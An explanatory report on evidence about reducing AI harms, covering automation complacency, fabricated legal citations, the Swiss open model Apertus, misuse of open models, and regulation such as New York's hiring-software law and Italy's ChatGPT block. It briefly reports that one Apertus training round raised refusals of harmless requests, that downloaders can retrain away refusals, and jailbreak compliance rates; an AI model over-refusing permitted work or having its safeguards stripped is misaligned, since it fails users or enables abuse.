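Several studies suggest that reliable AI makes people careless. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications with help from AI of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort, followed its recommendations more automatically, and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. The study was an experiment, so the quality of the AI caused these differences. In a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, 319 office workers reported thinking less critically about a task when they had more confidence in the AI, though the survey can't show whether confidence led to less critical thinking or the reverse.

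In one Louisiana court case, a clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer in the trademark case had put his brief through three rounds of AI review, and 14 of the 60 cases it cited still didn't exist. Both lawyers had relied on the same kind of system that made the mistakes to check for them.

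In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who saw a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the program had done better. Anthropic's 2026 study of its coding agent found that experienced users let it work without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble, which may be a sensible response to a more reliable tool.

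Carelessness can also add only so much harm per use. If people now catch half of an AI's mistakes, catching none would double the number that get through. A model that makes less than half as many mistakes would leave fewer uncaught per use even if its users caught none. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the better AI wasn't improved enough to make up for its users' carelessness. There is no similar limit on how often people use AI or how important the work they give it is.

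### What observation alone can establish

Observation can disprove some sweeping claims. Electricity use shows that a large improvement per use doesn't guarantee a smaller total. If the number of court cases still shows a fall after late additions are counted, it will show that a total can shrink while use grows, which some critics of the industry seem not to expect.

The record of fake citations in court can't show what would have happened if AI had developed more slowly. Better models, harsher judges and automatic citation checkers all reached the courts at about the same time, and any of them could have reduced the number of fake citations. Better records would help separate their effects. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database by 12 October 2026. In 466 of them, the AI tool was listed only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".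 Without knowing which model a lawyer used, nobody can check whether lawyers with newer models get into trouble less often.

Comparing states would also help. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court adopted a rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, UNC Law Library reports. Lawyers in Florida and neighbouring states can buy the same models. If fake citations fall faster in Florida than in similar states without such a rule, and Florida courts haven't stopped reporting them, the difference is evidence that the rule works, because better models would have reduced fake citations in all of these states.

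## Models built outside large companies

Another way to reduce AI's harms is to change who builds the models, or at least who runs them. "Open" AI covers three kinds of model, though people who favour this approach often talk about them as one. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish open-weight models, and public bodies and non-profits publish fully open ones. Communities and small teams make models for one language or one job, often by adapting somebody else's.

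| Kind of model | Harm it could reduce | How it could do so |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model from a company | Dependence on one supplier, loss of privacy | A hospital keeps its own copy and runs it on its own computers |
| Fully open model from a public or non-profit body | The same, plus secrecy about training data | Anyone can check which documents went into the model |
| Small model for one community or task | Poor service in small languages, high running costs | Speakers supply text, and a modest computer can run the result |

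A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the supplier raises prices or withdraws the product, and patient records never have to leave the building. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* adds that some leading companies block users in certain countries, whereas a hospital anywhere can download an open model if it has the computers to run it. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* says that researchers can, in principle, rerun an old analysis on the same published weights, but that closed models often perform better. Published weights don't show an artist whether a company trained on her pictures, so the developer would also have to publish the training data.

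### How Apertus treats other people's writing

The Swiss model Apertus is the most developed attempt to build a language model with public money. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

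Most of that text came from the web, where site owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Many owners blocked AI developers only after somebody had copied their pages. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version from the day of copying. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swiss team applied the owners' later wishes to the older copies. The team took the million largest English-language sites and the million largest in other languages, checked each site's file as of January 2025, and removed the text of any site that had opted out, including copies going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.

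The method treats silence as consent, so a site's text stayed in if the site had no file or was too small to make the list. A writer who blocks AI developers on her own site also can't stop them from using copies of her work that fans post elsewhere.

The team also tried to stop the model from reciting what it had read. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text from the tokens before it. Apertus uses a variant called the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the lesson:

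L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, P is the probability that the model gives it, Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The training program excludes about 2% of tokens, choosing them by a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before, so it excludes the same tokens each time a passage appears. A 500-token passage has about ten excluded tokens. If the model could guess each one correctly half the time, it would get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts.

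To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in the training text, some once and others up to 128 times. They then gave the finished model the start of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. The overlap was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the same as for books the model had never seen.

The method failed on some famous texts. The model reproduced 22 of 10,672 planted passages almost word for word, including parts of Shakespeare, Keats and the Bible. The web holds many copies of these texts, and a different line break can change which tokens the method leaves out, so a token missing from one copy appears in another. The lyrics of a recent hit are under copyright and also appear on many websites with small differences, so the method would probably protect them less well than an obscure novel.

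Training data can be fully public and still be hard to understand. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside assessment of the newer version's summary, gave it 54% for transparency, a grade of C. The score for web-crawled material was close to zero because the summary said the developers had used crawlers but gave no details. The grade applies only to the summary, and an expert can still download the datasets. But an artist who wants to know whether they include her work is more likely to start with the summary.

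### Languages and test results

Apertus's training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. Its developers trained it to hold conversations in 149 languages and tested it in 94, so for most of the 1,811 there is no evidence of how well it works.

The clearest benefit is in Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation. Apertus 70B scored 44.7 when translating from the standard written form of Romansh into German, while Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size, scored 35.6. Both scored much lower when translating into Romansh, with Apertus at 15.2 and Llama at 11.9 for the regional variety Sursilvan. Somebody who reads Romansh poorly could use Apertus to understand an official letter, but shouldn't rely on it to write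 one.

The developers released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. They continued training the earlier models on more text, images and audio, then trained them in several rounds to follow instructions, solve problems and respond to people. The new version can also reason at length before it answers. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the 70-billion-parameter models with others, including Gemma 4, Google's 31-billion-parameter open-weight model. All scores are percentages, measured with the reasoning mode switched off.

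| Test | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 90.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 78.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 92.0 |
| Swiss knowledge (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 77.8 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 61.9 | 67.0 | 64.8 |

Google's model is less than half the size of Apertus and did better on five of the six tests, including the one about Switzerland, so size evidently doesn't explain Apertus's lower scores. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a government programme that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that truly open developers have to do without some data and that performance suffers. The exception is TruthfulQA, in the last row, where Apertus 1.5 beat all four company models.

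The new version also provides a fairly clean example of training changing a model's behavior without changing its size. One round of training the 70B model to prefer better-rated answers raised its score on BBQ, a test of whether models fall back on social stereotypes, from 68.1 to 80.5. The same round made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like harmful ones.

### A year of use

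By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Downloads are a weak measure of use, since one engineer can download a model many times without using it. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments by outside organisations and more than a hundred adapted versions.

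The canton of Ticino uses the Apertus model to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and would rather not send them to a commercial service. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the Basel news site Bajour runs the model on its own machines to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Researchers at EPFL have built medical models on Apertus, and AI Singapore has adapted it for South-East Asian languages. EPFL also reports 16 compact versions for less powerful computers.

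Ticino and Bajour gain privacy by running the model themselves, which they could do with any open-weight model. Because this model is fully open, they can also find out what data it was trained on, which Bajour's editor gives as a reason for choosing it.

The most informative test in real use comes from Zurich and closely resembles the shopkeeper's case. The digital agency Liip runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions from the city's official web pages. The main version uses GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in an OpenAI family, and another uses Apertus. Liip (2026) automatically scored the answers given to real users. In the weeks after both upgrades, it rated 87% of Luna's answers as good and 59% of Apertus 1.5's, up from 40% for the first version of Apertus. On faithfulness, or how closely answers kept to the city's documents, Luna scored 0.84 and Apertus 0.56.

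These figures come from 287 answers from Apertus and 216 from Luna, and the users of the two versions mostly asked different questions. The versions also differed in more than the model. The Apertus version used weaker software to find the right documents, and Liip gave it half as much text because Apertus cost about four times as much per token. The model got a date wrong in an answer about Zurich's population partly because the search had ranked documents from 2010 to 2013 first. Whichever component was at fault, a shopkeeper who asked both versions about a city rule in August 2026 would have taken a greater risk by believing the public model.

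When Liip asked two versions of Apertus the same 20 questions, acceptable answers fell from 20 with the first version to 17 with the second, but this result looks worse than it is. Asked who the mayor was, the first version gave an outdated name, and the second replied that its documents didn't contain the answer. Liip's scale gave the outdated name 3 points out of 6 and the refusal 2, although the refusal is better for somebody about to act on the answer. According to the OpenAI researchers, this kind of scoring teaches models to guess.

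### The case for public AI

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier see Apertus as the start of something larger. In *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), they accept that AI does serious harm now, including lost jobs, appropriated creative work and wasted energy, but they blame business strategies and weak regulation, not the technology. They argue that a public developer would have no reason to chase higher test scores to please investors. It could train on properly licensed data, use renewable energy, choose a model size that balances cost and usefulness, and sell the service at cost, like a water company.

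Apertus does some of this. Its developers trained it using Swiss hydropower. Sanders and Schneier estimate that the computing would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial prices, which a small country can afford. But Switzerland already had the supercomputer it needed, which many countries lack.

The argument is strongest for harms of production, which the developer controls, and weaker for harms of intended use. Apertus's licence allows commercial use, so an employer could build wage-setting software on a public model as easily as on a private one. Public ownership would help only if the public body also ran the service and refused such customers, and even then the employer could use a different model.

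Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that Apertus lets content owners opt out but doesn't pay those who stay in. Large companies have begun to pay for some content, so a public developer that doesn't may fall further behind on data and treat creators less fairly. They also acknowledge that the scientists have kept the project independent of Swiss politics. The scientists wrote a charter of principles for the model and surveyed about 140 residents, whose agreement with the principles averaged 97%. The result is reassuring, but residents had no power to change the model, as voters might with an electricity company.

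The need for funding could bring back the incentives that public AI is supposed to remove. Outside Switzerland, the official way to use Apertus is through a non-profit service described in Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. The service runs on donated computing, and Sanders and Schneier report that it may try advertising or subscriptions. Advertising would give even a non-profit a reason to keep people talking to its chatbot.

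Current AI, a partnership founded at the Paris AI summit in 2025, aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to company models. Its first prototype, Alpha Chat, runs on Apertus, and contributors built it in seven weeks, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. The chatbot doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to stay longer than they need. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent and lets them delete all their data with one click. Private companies could add all of these features, so the need for a public project to try them supports Sanders and Schneier's view that incentives matter, though a seven-week prototype can't show that users are better off.

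### Who still owns the chips

Some critics of the industry doubt that openness changes much. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, *Nature*, 2024) examines the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power that AI requires. It finds that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power in the industry, and that companies often use the language of openness in ways that increase it. An earlier version of the argument, *Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023), helps explain why. Few organisations other than large companies have the resources to build a large model from scratch and run it for many people. Those companies can also set technical standards by releasing models, and then benefit from the free work of everyone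 who improves those models.

Much of this is true of Apertus. The Swiss supercomputer has nearly 11,000 Nvidia chips, so public money for training still goes to the industry's main chip supplier. Amazon's cloud business is among the donors that keep the international service running. The fourfold price difference that Liip found is what one would expect if serving a model cheaply depends on scale and specialised software. Singapore's national programme built its early models from scratch, then switched to adapting models from Google and Alibaba, whose training data it couldn't see.

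However, a publication from the AI Now Institute, where West works, calls meaningful openness a key part of public-interest AI because it challenges the few companies that now act as gatekeepers. This is compatible with the *Nature* article, which objects to relying on openness alone. Besides publishing weights, Sanders and Schneier propose public computers and permanent institutions to maintain the models, which resembles the alternatives that Powell and Jung want governments to fund.

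A model like Apertus can partly protect people from harm caused by a supplier's decisions, even if the chip market stays just as concentrated. Liip gets Apertus from a Swiss hosting company and could switch hosts, or run the model itself, if the price rose or the terms changed. It would still depend indirectly on Nvidia, but no single company could switch off its chatbot.

### Copies that nobody can recall

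The freedom to keep a copy has a serious drawback. If a company finds that people are using its online chatbot to produce abusive material, it can block them, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't block them from using it, and can't filter or withdraw their copies. In Gans's terms, release is irreversible, so it calls for more confidence beforehand that the model is safe.

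Downloaders can also remove the safeguards. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that further training can undo any refusals that developers build into an open model. So they filtered the training text itself, removing the 5% of documents that looked most toxic in each of nine languages. For the same reason, they chose not to spend effort on resisting jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's refusals, and left that protection to whoever runs the model. This is reasonable for a city government, which will install a filter, but it does not stop a blackmailer from running the model without one.

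The first version's results on HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, reflect that choice. Apertus 70B complied with 10% of direct requests and 36% of requests using known jailbreaks. Among company models of about the same size, Llama 3.3 complied with 25% and 42%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 13% and 10%. Open models don't have to be easy to trick. A determined person can still retrain them, but many people who misuse AI are not that determined, so raising the effort required still matters.

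The worst documented misuse is the production of child sexual abuse imagery. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such imagery, reported that offenders were making it with freely available image models, which they could run at home unmonitored. It had found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged almost 3,000 to be criminal under British law. The problem grew as the technology improved. The foundation confirmed two AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. Better detection may explain some of that rise, but hardly all of it.

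Some offenders make these images from pictures of real victims or of children they know, which harms the children depicted. The images can also harm others, because police can lose time trying to identify a child who doesn't exist.

Training data also played a part. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web images that developers had used to train popular open image models, included links to hundreds of known abuse images. Thiel could check only because the list was public, and outsiders can't check a company's secret dataset. The list's publishers took it down and later issued a cleaned version, but they couldn't fix or recall the open models that other people had already trained on it and downloaded.

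Closed products aren't safe by default. The chatbot Grok also produced sexual images of real people, but because xAI runs it on its own servers, someone could order the company to stop.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that open releases should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. By that standard, the first good open image models did great damage, because nothing else let offenders make such images privately and in quantity. Apertus probably adds little risk, because it produces only text and stronger open-weight models were already available when it came out. The main exception is its unusual range of languages, since Hernández-Cano and colleagues worry about propaganda in languages that few other models write well.

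### Measured harm and the need for capability

The harms of open models are better documented than their benefits. The Internet Watch Foundation can count images, but there is no record when Ticino's migration office avoids sending a confidential document to a foreign company. Swissinfo and EPFL report downloads and deployments, and Liip reports the quality of answers. None of the three compares how many people suffered a particular harm before and after an organisation switched to Apertus.

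The memorisation test comes closest, because it measures something writers object to and the result was good. But it covers only what the model can reproduce, and most writers in the current lawsuits also object to the copying that happens before training.

Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. Ticino could count the confidential documents that staff paste into commercial translation tools, before and after the change, and have translators record serious errors. If leaks fell and errors didn't rise, the canton would have shown a reduction in harm. Liip could record how often residents acted on a wrong answer. Given current scores, Apertus might well do poorly in that study.

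Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, says that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Much of what it offers, such as respecting opt-outs, publishing data, keeping documents on site and deleting a conversation on request, works equally well with a weak model. Accuracy does depend on capability, but the model that beat Apertus in Zurich was the smallest and cheapest of its family. The city therefore needed only a well-trained small model with good software for finding documents.

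Supporters of acceleration could fairly reply that small models have benefited a lot from large ones. Apertus's developers used a model from Alibaba to grade its answers during training, and many community models start from company weights. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that works with Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. If that lag held, slower progress at the frontier would eventually slow public models too. But faster progress wouldn't give Apertus's developers the data they have chosen not to use, or a larger share of the Swiss supercomputer.

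## Studies of laws, enforcement and lawsuits

Laws and lawsuits can reduce harm by changing what companies must do or what they have to pay, regardless of who built the model. Researchers usually judge whether a law has worked by comparing the amount of harm before and after it took effect. This method is weak because companies change for many reasons at once. In the year after a new AI law, a company may also switch to a better model, lose a big customer or get bad press, and researchers who simply compare the two periods will attribute the effects of all these changes to the law.

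As with Florida's rule on citations, a similar place without the law helps, because researchers can subtract the change that happened there:

effect of the law = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose complaints about a type of software fall from 100 to 70 in a state that regulates it, and from 100 to 85 in a neighbouring state that doesn't. A difference-in-differences study would estimate that the law prevented 15 complaints, the difference between the two declines. This assumes that complaints would have changed by the same amount in both states without the law. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether complaints in the two states moved together in earlier years.

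For AI, comparing states with and without a law can also understate the law's effect. A company that changes its chatbot to satisfy one government may release the same version everywhere, which would reduce harm in the comparison state too.

### Why cars became safer

Cars are a good test of the case for acceleration because Jensen Huang used them to argue that technology makes products safer. American cars have also had federal safety standards since 1968, and a federal database has covered every fatal crash since 1975.

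US deaths in cars and light trucks fell by 81% per mile between 1960 and 2012, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. The number of deaths fell by only 23%, from 28,183 to 21,696, because Americans drove four times as many miles in 2012 as in 1960.

Better vehicles explain about half of the improvement per mile. Kahane estimates that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 carried 56% less risk of death than its 1960 counterpart, given the same drivers, roads and medicine. Everything else, including new motorways, faster ambulances, less drunk driving and baby boomers aging past their most dangerous driving years, reduced the remaining risk by 57%. The two effects multiply, leaving 0.44 × 0.43, or 19%, of the original risk.

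These figures are based on dozens of studies of single devices, which typically compared cars built just before a model got the device with cars built just after. Of 1,000 unbelted drivers who died in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology, a steering column that absorbs the impact would have saved 121, seat belts another 369, and airbags about 129 of the remaining 510. Kahane applied such estimates to real crashes and calculated that 613,501 lives were saved from 1960 to 2012.

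It is harder to determine how much of this was due to regulation. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits federal standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, and values the total benefits at $17.3 trillion. But the dollar figure includes devices that carmakers installed before the agency proposed to require them. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) separated the benefits of those devices from the rest in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*.

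| Billions of 2019 dollars, 1968–2019 | Voluntary | Due to federal standards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 464 | 586 | 1,050 |
| Benefit | 6,423 | 10,888 | 17,311 |

By this count, standards produced 63% of the benefit. The method starts with the share of new vehicles that had a device in the last model year before NHTSA proposed a rule. If 30% had it then and all of them had it two years later, the method credits the rule with the other 70% from that point on.

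The method probably gives the standards too much credit, because it assumes that voluntary installation would have stayed at 30%. Consumer ratings also gave carmakers a reason to improve. IIHS, a crash-testing institute funded by American insurers, attributes safer vehicles to both federal standards and consumer ratings, and began its own tests in 1995 to encourage designs that went beyond the federal rules. The method may also err in the other direction, because some early devices that Simons and colleagues counted as voluntary may not have met the final standard. Even if standards deserved only half of the credit in the table, they would have produced about $5.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of less than $0.6 trillion.

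Seat belts show the difference between inventing a safety device and requiring its use. Factory-fitted lap belts were available in some American cars from 1956, and federal standards later required belts in every new car, but many people didn't wear them. Kahane found only one abrupt improvement in vehicle safety in the whole period, between 1984 and 1988, when new state laws led millions of people to buckle belts that had been in their cars for years.

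Huang's example therefore supports developing safety technology, but it doesn't show that companies will install it everywhere, that people will use it, or that greater capability alone makes a product safer. The closest equivalent of a more capable model is arguably a more powerful engine, and more powerful engines are not credited with saving these lives. General technical progress did help with some devices, such as electronic stability control, which depends on sensors and computing.

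### Whether safety rules make people careless

Dell'Acqua's recruiters were less attentive when they had better AI, and economists have argued for half a century about whether safer cars similarly make drivers less careful. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found evidence that drivers had taken more risks since federal regulation began. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman said he had found that the rules caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of drivers killed didn't change. He also called the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo, though he still expects every regulation to provoke some offsetting behaviour.

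Most later research found that safety devices had a larger effect than any riskier driving they encouraged. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other studies in which seat belts and federally required designs substantially reduced deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but far too little to cancel the benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offsetting behaviour.

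The best evidence comes from comparing states that passed seat-belt laws at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts save lives, but significantly fewer than NHTSA had estimated, so the agency's totals warrant some caution. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that laws allowing police to stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5% to 9%. States with and without these laws had followed similar trends beforehand. If belted drivers had become reckless, pedestrian and cyclist deaths should have risen, but only a few versions of the analysis showed an increase.

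Anderson and colleagues also studied weaker laws, under which police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. Both kinds of law require drivers to wear seat belts, but the weaker laws had smaller effects, and in some versions of the analysis no clear effect. How easily police could enforce the requirement seems to have mattered a lot.

Peltzman's theory has more support in motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Racing drivers have a much stronger incentive than commuters to turn extra safety into speed. An AI company trying to release an agent before its rivals may be more like a racing driver than a commuter.

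### New York's hiring-software law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Under Local Law 144, employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the software every year for race and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

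Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't ban software with a low one.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked whether employers were publishing audit reports and notices to candidates. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

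These low numbers don't prove that hundreds of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have emailed their notices after people applied. The study also took place only a few months after the law came into force and mostly covered companies that hire graduates of one university.

But the law's wording would make violations hard to identify even with a perfect search. It covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers used the same program, only one might need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether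 a missing audit is a violation.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Clients had reason to withhold a bad result, since it could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) identifies another problem, which is that the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

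The state comptroller, New York's official auditor, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that only two people complained about hiring software in the two years.

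If the comptroller's staff were right about all 17, the city caught at most 6% of the problems in the cases it reviewed. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year. Even if the city always imposed the maximum, an employer that broke the law and was reviewed would have faced an expected fine of about $32,000. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a client to keep a bad audit private.

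Complaints were always a poor way to enforce Local Law 144, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, whereas a police officer can see an unfastened seat belt. Car standards also bind the manufacturer before it sells the car, while Local Law 144 binds employers, most of whom lease their software from a vendor and can't inspect or repair it.

The law has had some effect. It created a market for auditors, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. The city has also accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints properly and having the software demonstrated where appropriate. But nobody has shown that hiring discrimination rose or fell. Researchers could test this by sending matched fictitious applications to employers in New York and in similar cities without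 an audit law. Because the city has promised a crackdown, they have a second chance to collect baseline data, this time before enforcement tightens.

### Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority acted much faster. It blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. It lifted the block four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes.

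OpenAI published an explanation of how it used personal data for training and gave Europeans, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to this use. It asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. The law could also make the company offer a remedy for false statements about people, but the technology limited what that remedy could be. People could request that the statements be deleted, but OpenAI said that correcting them was technically impossible at the time.

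Judging by the timing, the block very likely caused the changes made specifically for Italy. Whether it caused the others is less clear. A few days before the block ended, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. This may have been a response to Italy, to other European regulators or to business customers who wanted privacy. Because the change was worldwide, there is no unaffected country to compare with.

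Economists focused more on the drawbacks of Italy's block on ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) both used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian developers with those in countries where ChatGPT stayed available.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
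|---|---|---|
| Developers | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the block and four during it | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Main result | No systematic change in experienced developers' overall output | Productivity fell by 6.4% |
| Less experienced developers | About 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days | Lost the most productivity |

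The studies disagree most about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was wasting beginners' time with wrong answers they couldn't recognise. They cite research in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and users missed the errors 39% of the time. Bonabi and colleagues reply that a few days is too short a period to judge because software projects go through long cycles of writing, testing and review. Both results could be right if beginners did better for two days without the bad advice, then did worse without the help. The longer study is the better guide to the harm from a month's block, although it covers only public projects and a version of ChatGPT that is now very old.

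Early estimates deserve particular caution. An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. That drop did not appear with the later data and methods.

Some Italians got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs of increased use of virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Developers could also keep using GitHub's AI assistant. Evasion reduced both the disruption the block caused and whatever protection it gave, but OpenAI was still under pressure because it wanted its Italian customers back.

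Neither team measured whether Italians' privacy improved, which was the purpose of the block, so there is an estimate of its temporary harm but not of its more lasting benefit. The block did get OpenAI to negotiate within a month, while New York's law had produced very little after two years. The Italian authority could remove the product from the market, and it was dealing with the company that could change the product.

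### What a $1.5 billion settlement changed

Authors have sued AI companies for copyright infringement, with mixed results. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two California judges ruled in June 2025 that AI companies' training on books was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. The judge who ruled for Meta added that such copying will often be illegal. The judge in the Anthropic case held that fair use covered training on books but not keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

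In September 2026, a US appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal research service Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is legal. Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) describes the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, which were still pending in November.

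The settlement came to about $3,000 a book before legal fees, for roughly half a million books. It compensated authors for a past harm, which none of the technical improvements in this report has done. Writers whose work was not on the list got nothing. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but didn't have to withdraw the models it had already released.

The settlement made piracy expensive, but it didn't establish that companies must pay to train on a book. Anthropic had already started buying printed books in bulk and scanning them, which the judge found lawful. The rulings therefore give developers a reason to buy cheap books instead of downloading pirated ones. This helps booksellers more than writers, because the author earns nothing when a company buys a second-hand copy for $10.

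Whether developers have changed their behaviour is unknown, because they rarely disclose where they got their data. Licensing deals are only weak evidence of a change, since OpenAI signed its first agreements with news organisations in 2023, before any of these rulings. The settlement may also be a weak deterrent, because it cost Anthropic less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had valued the company in the month it agreed to pay.

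### What regulation and liability cost

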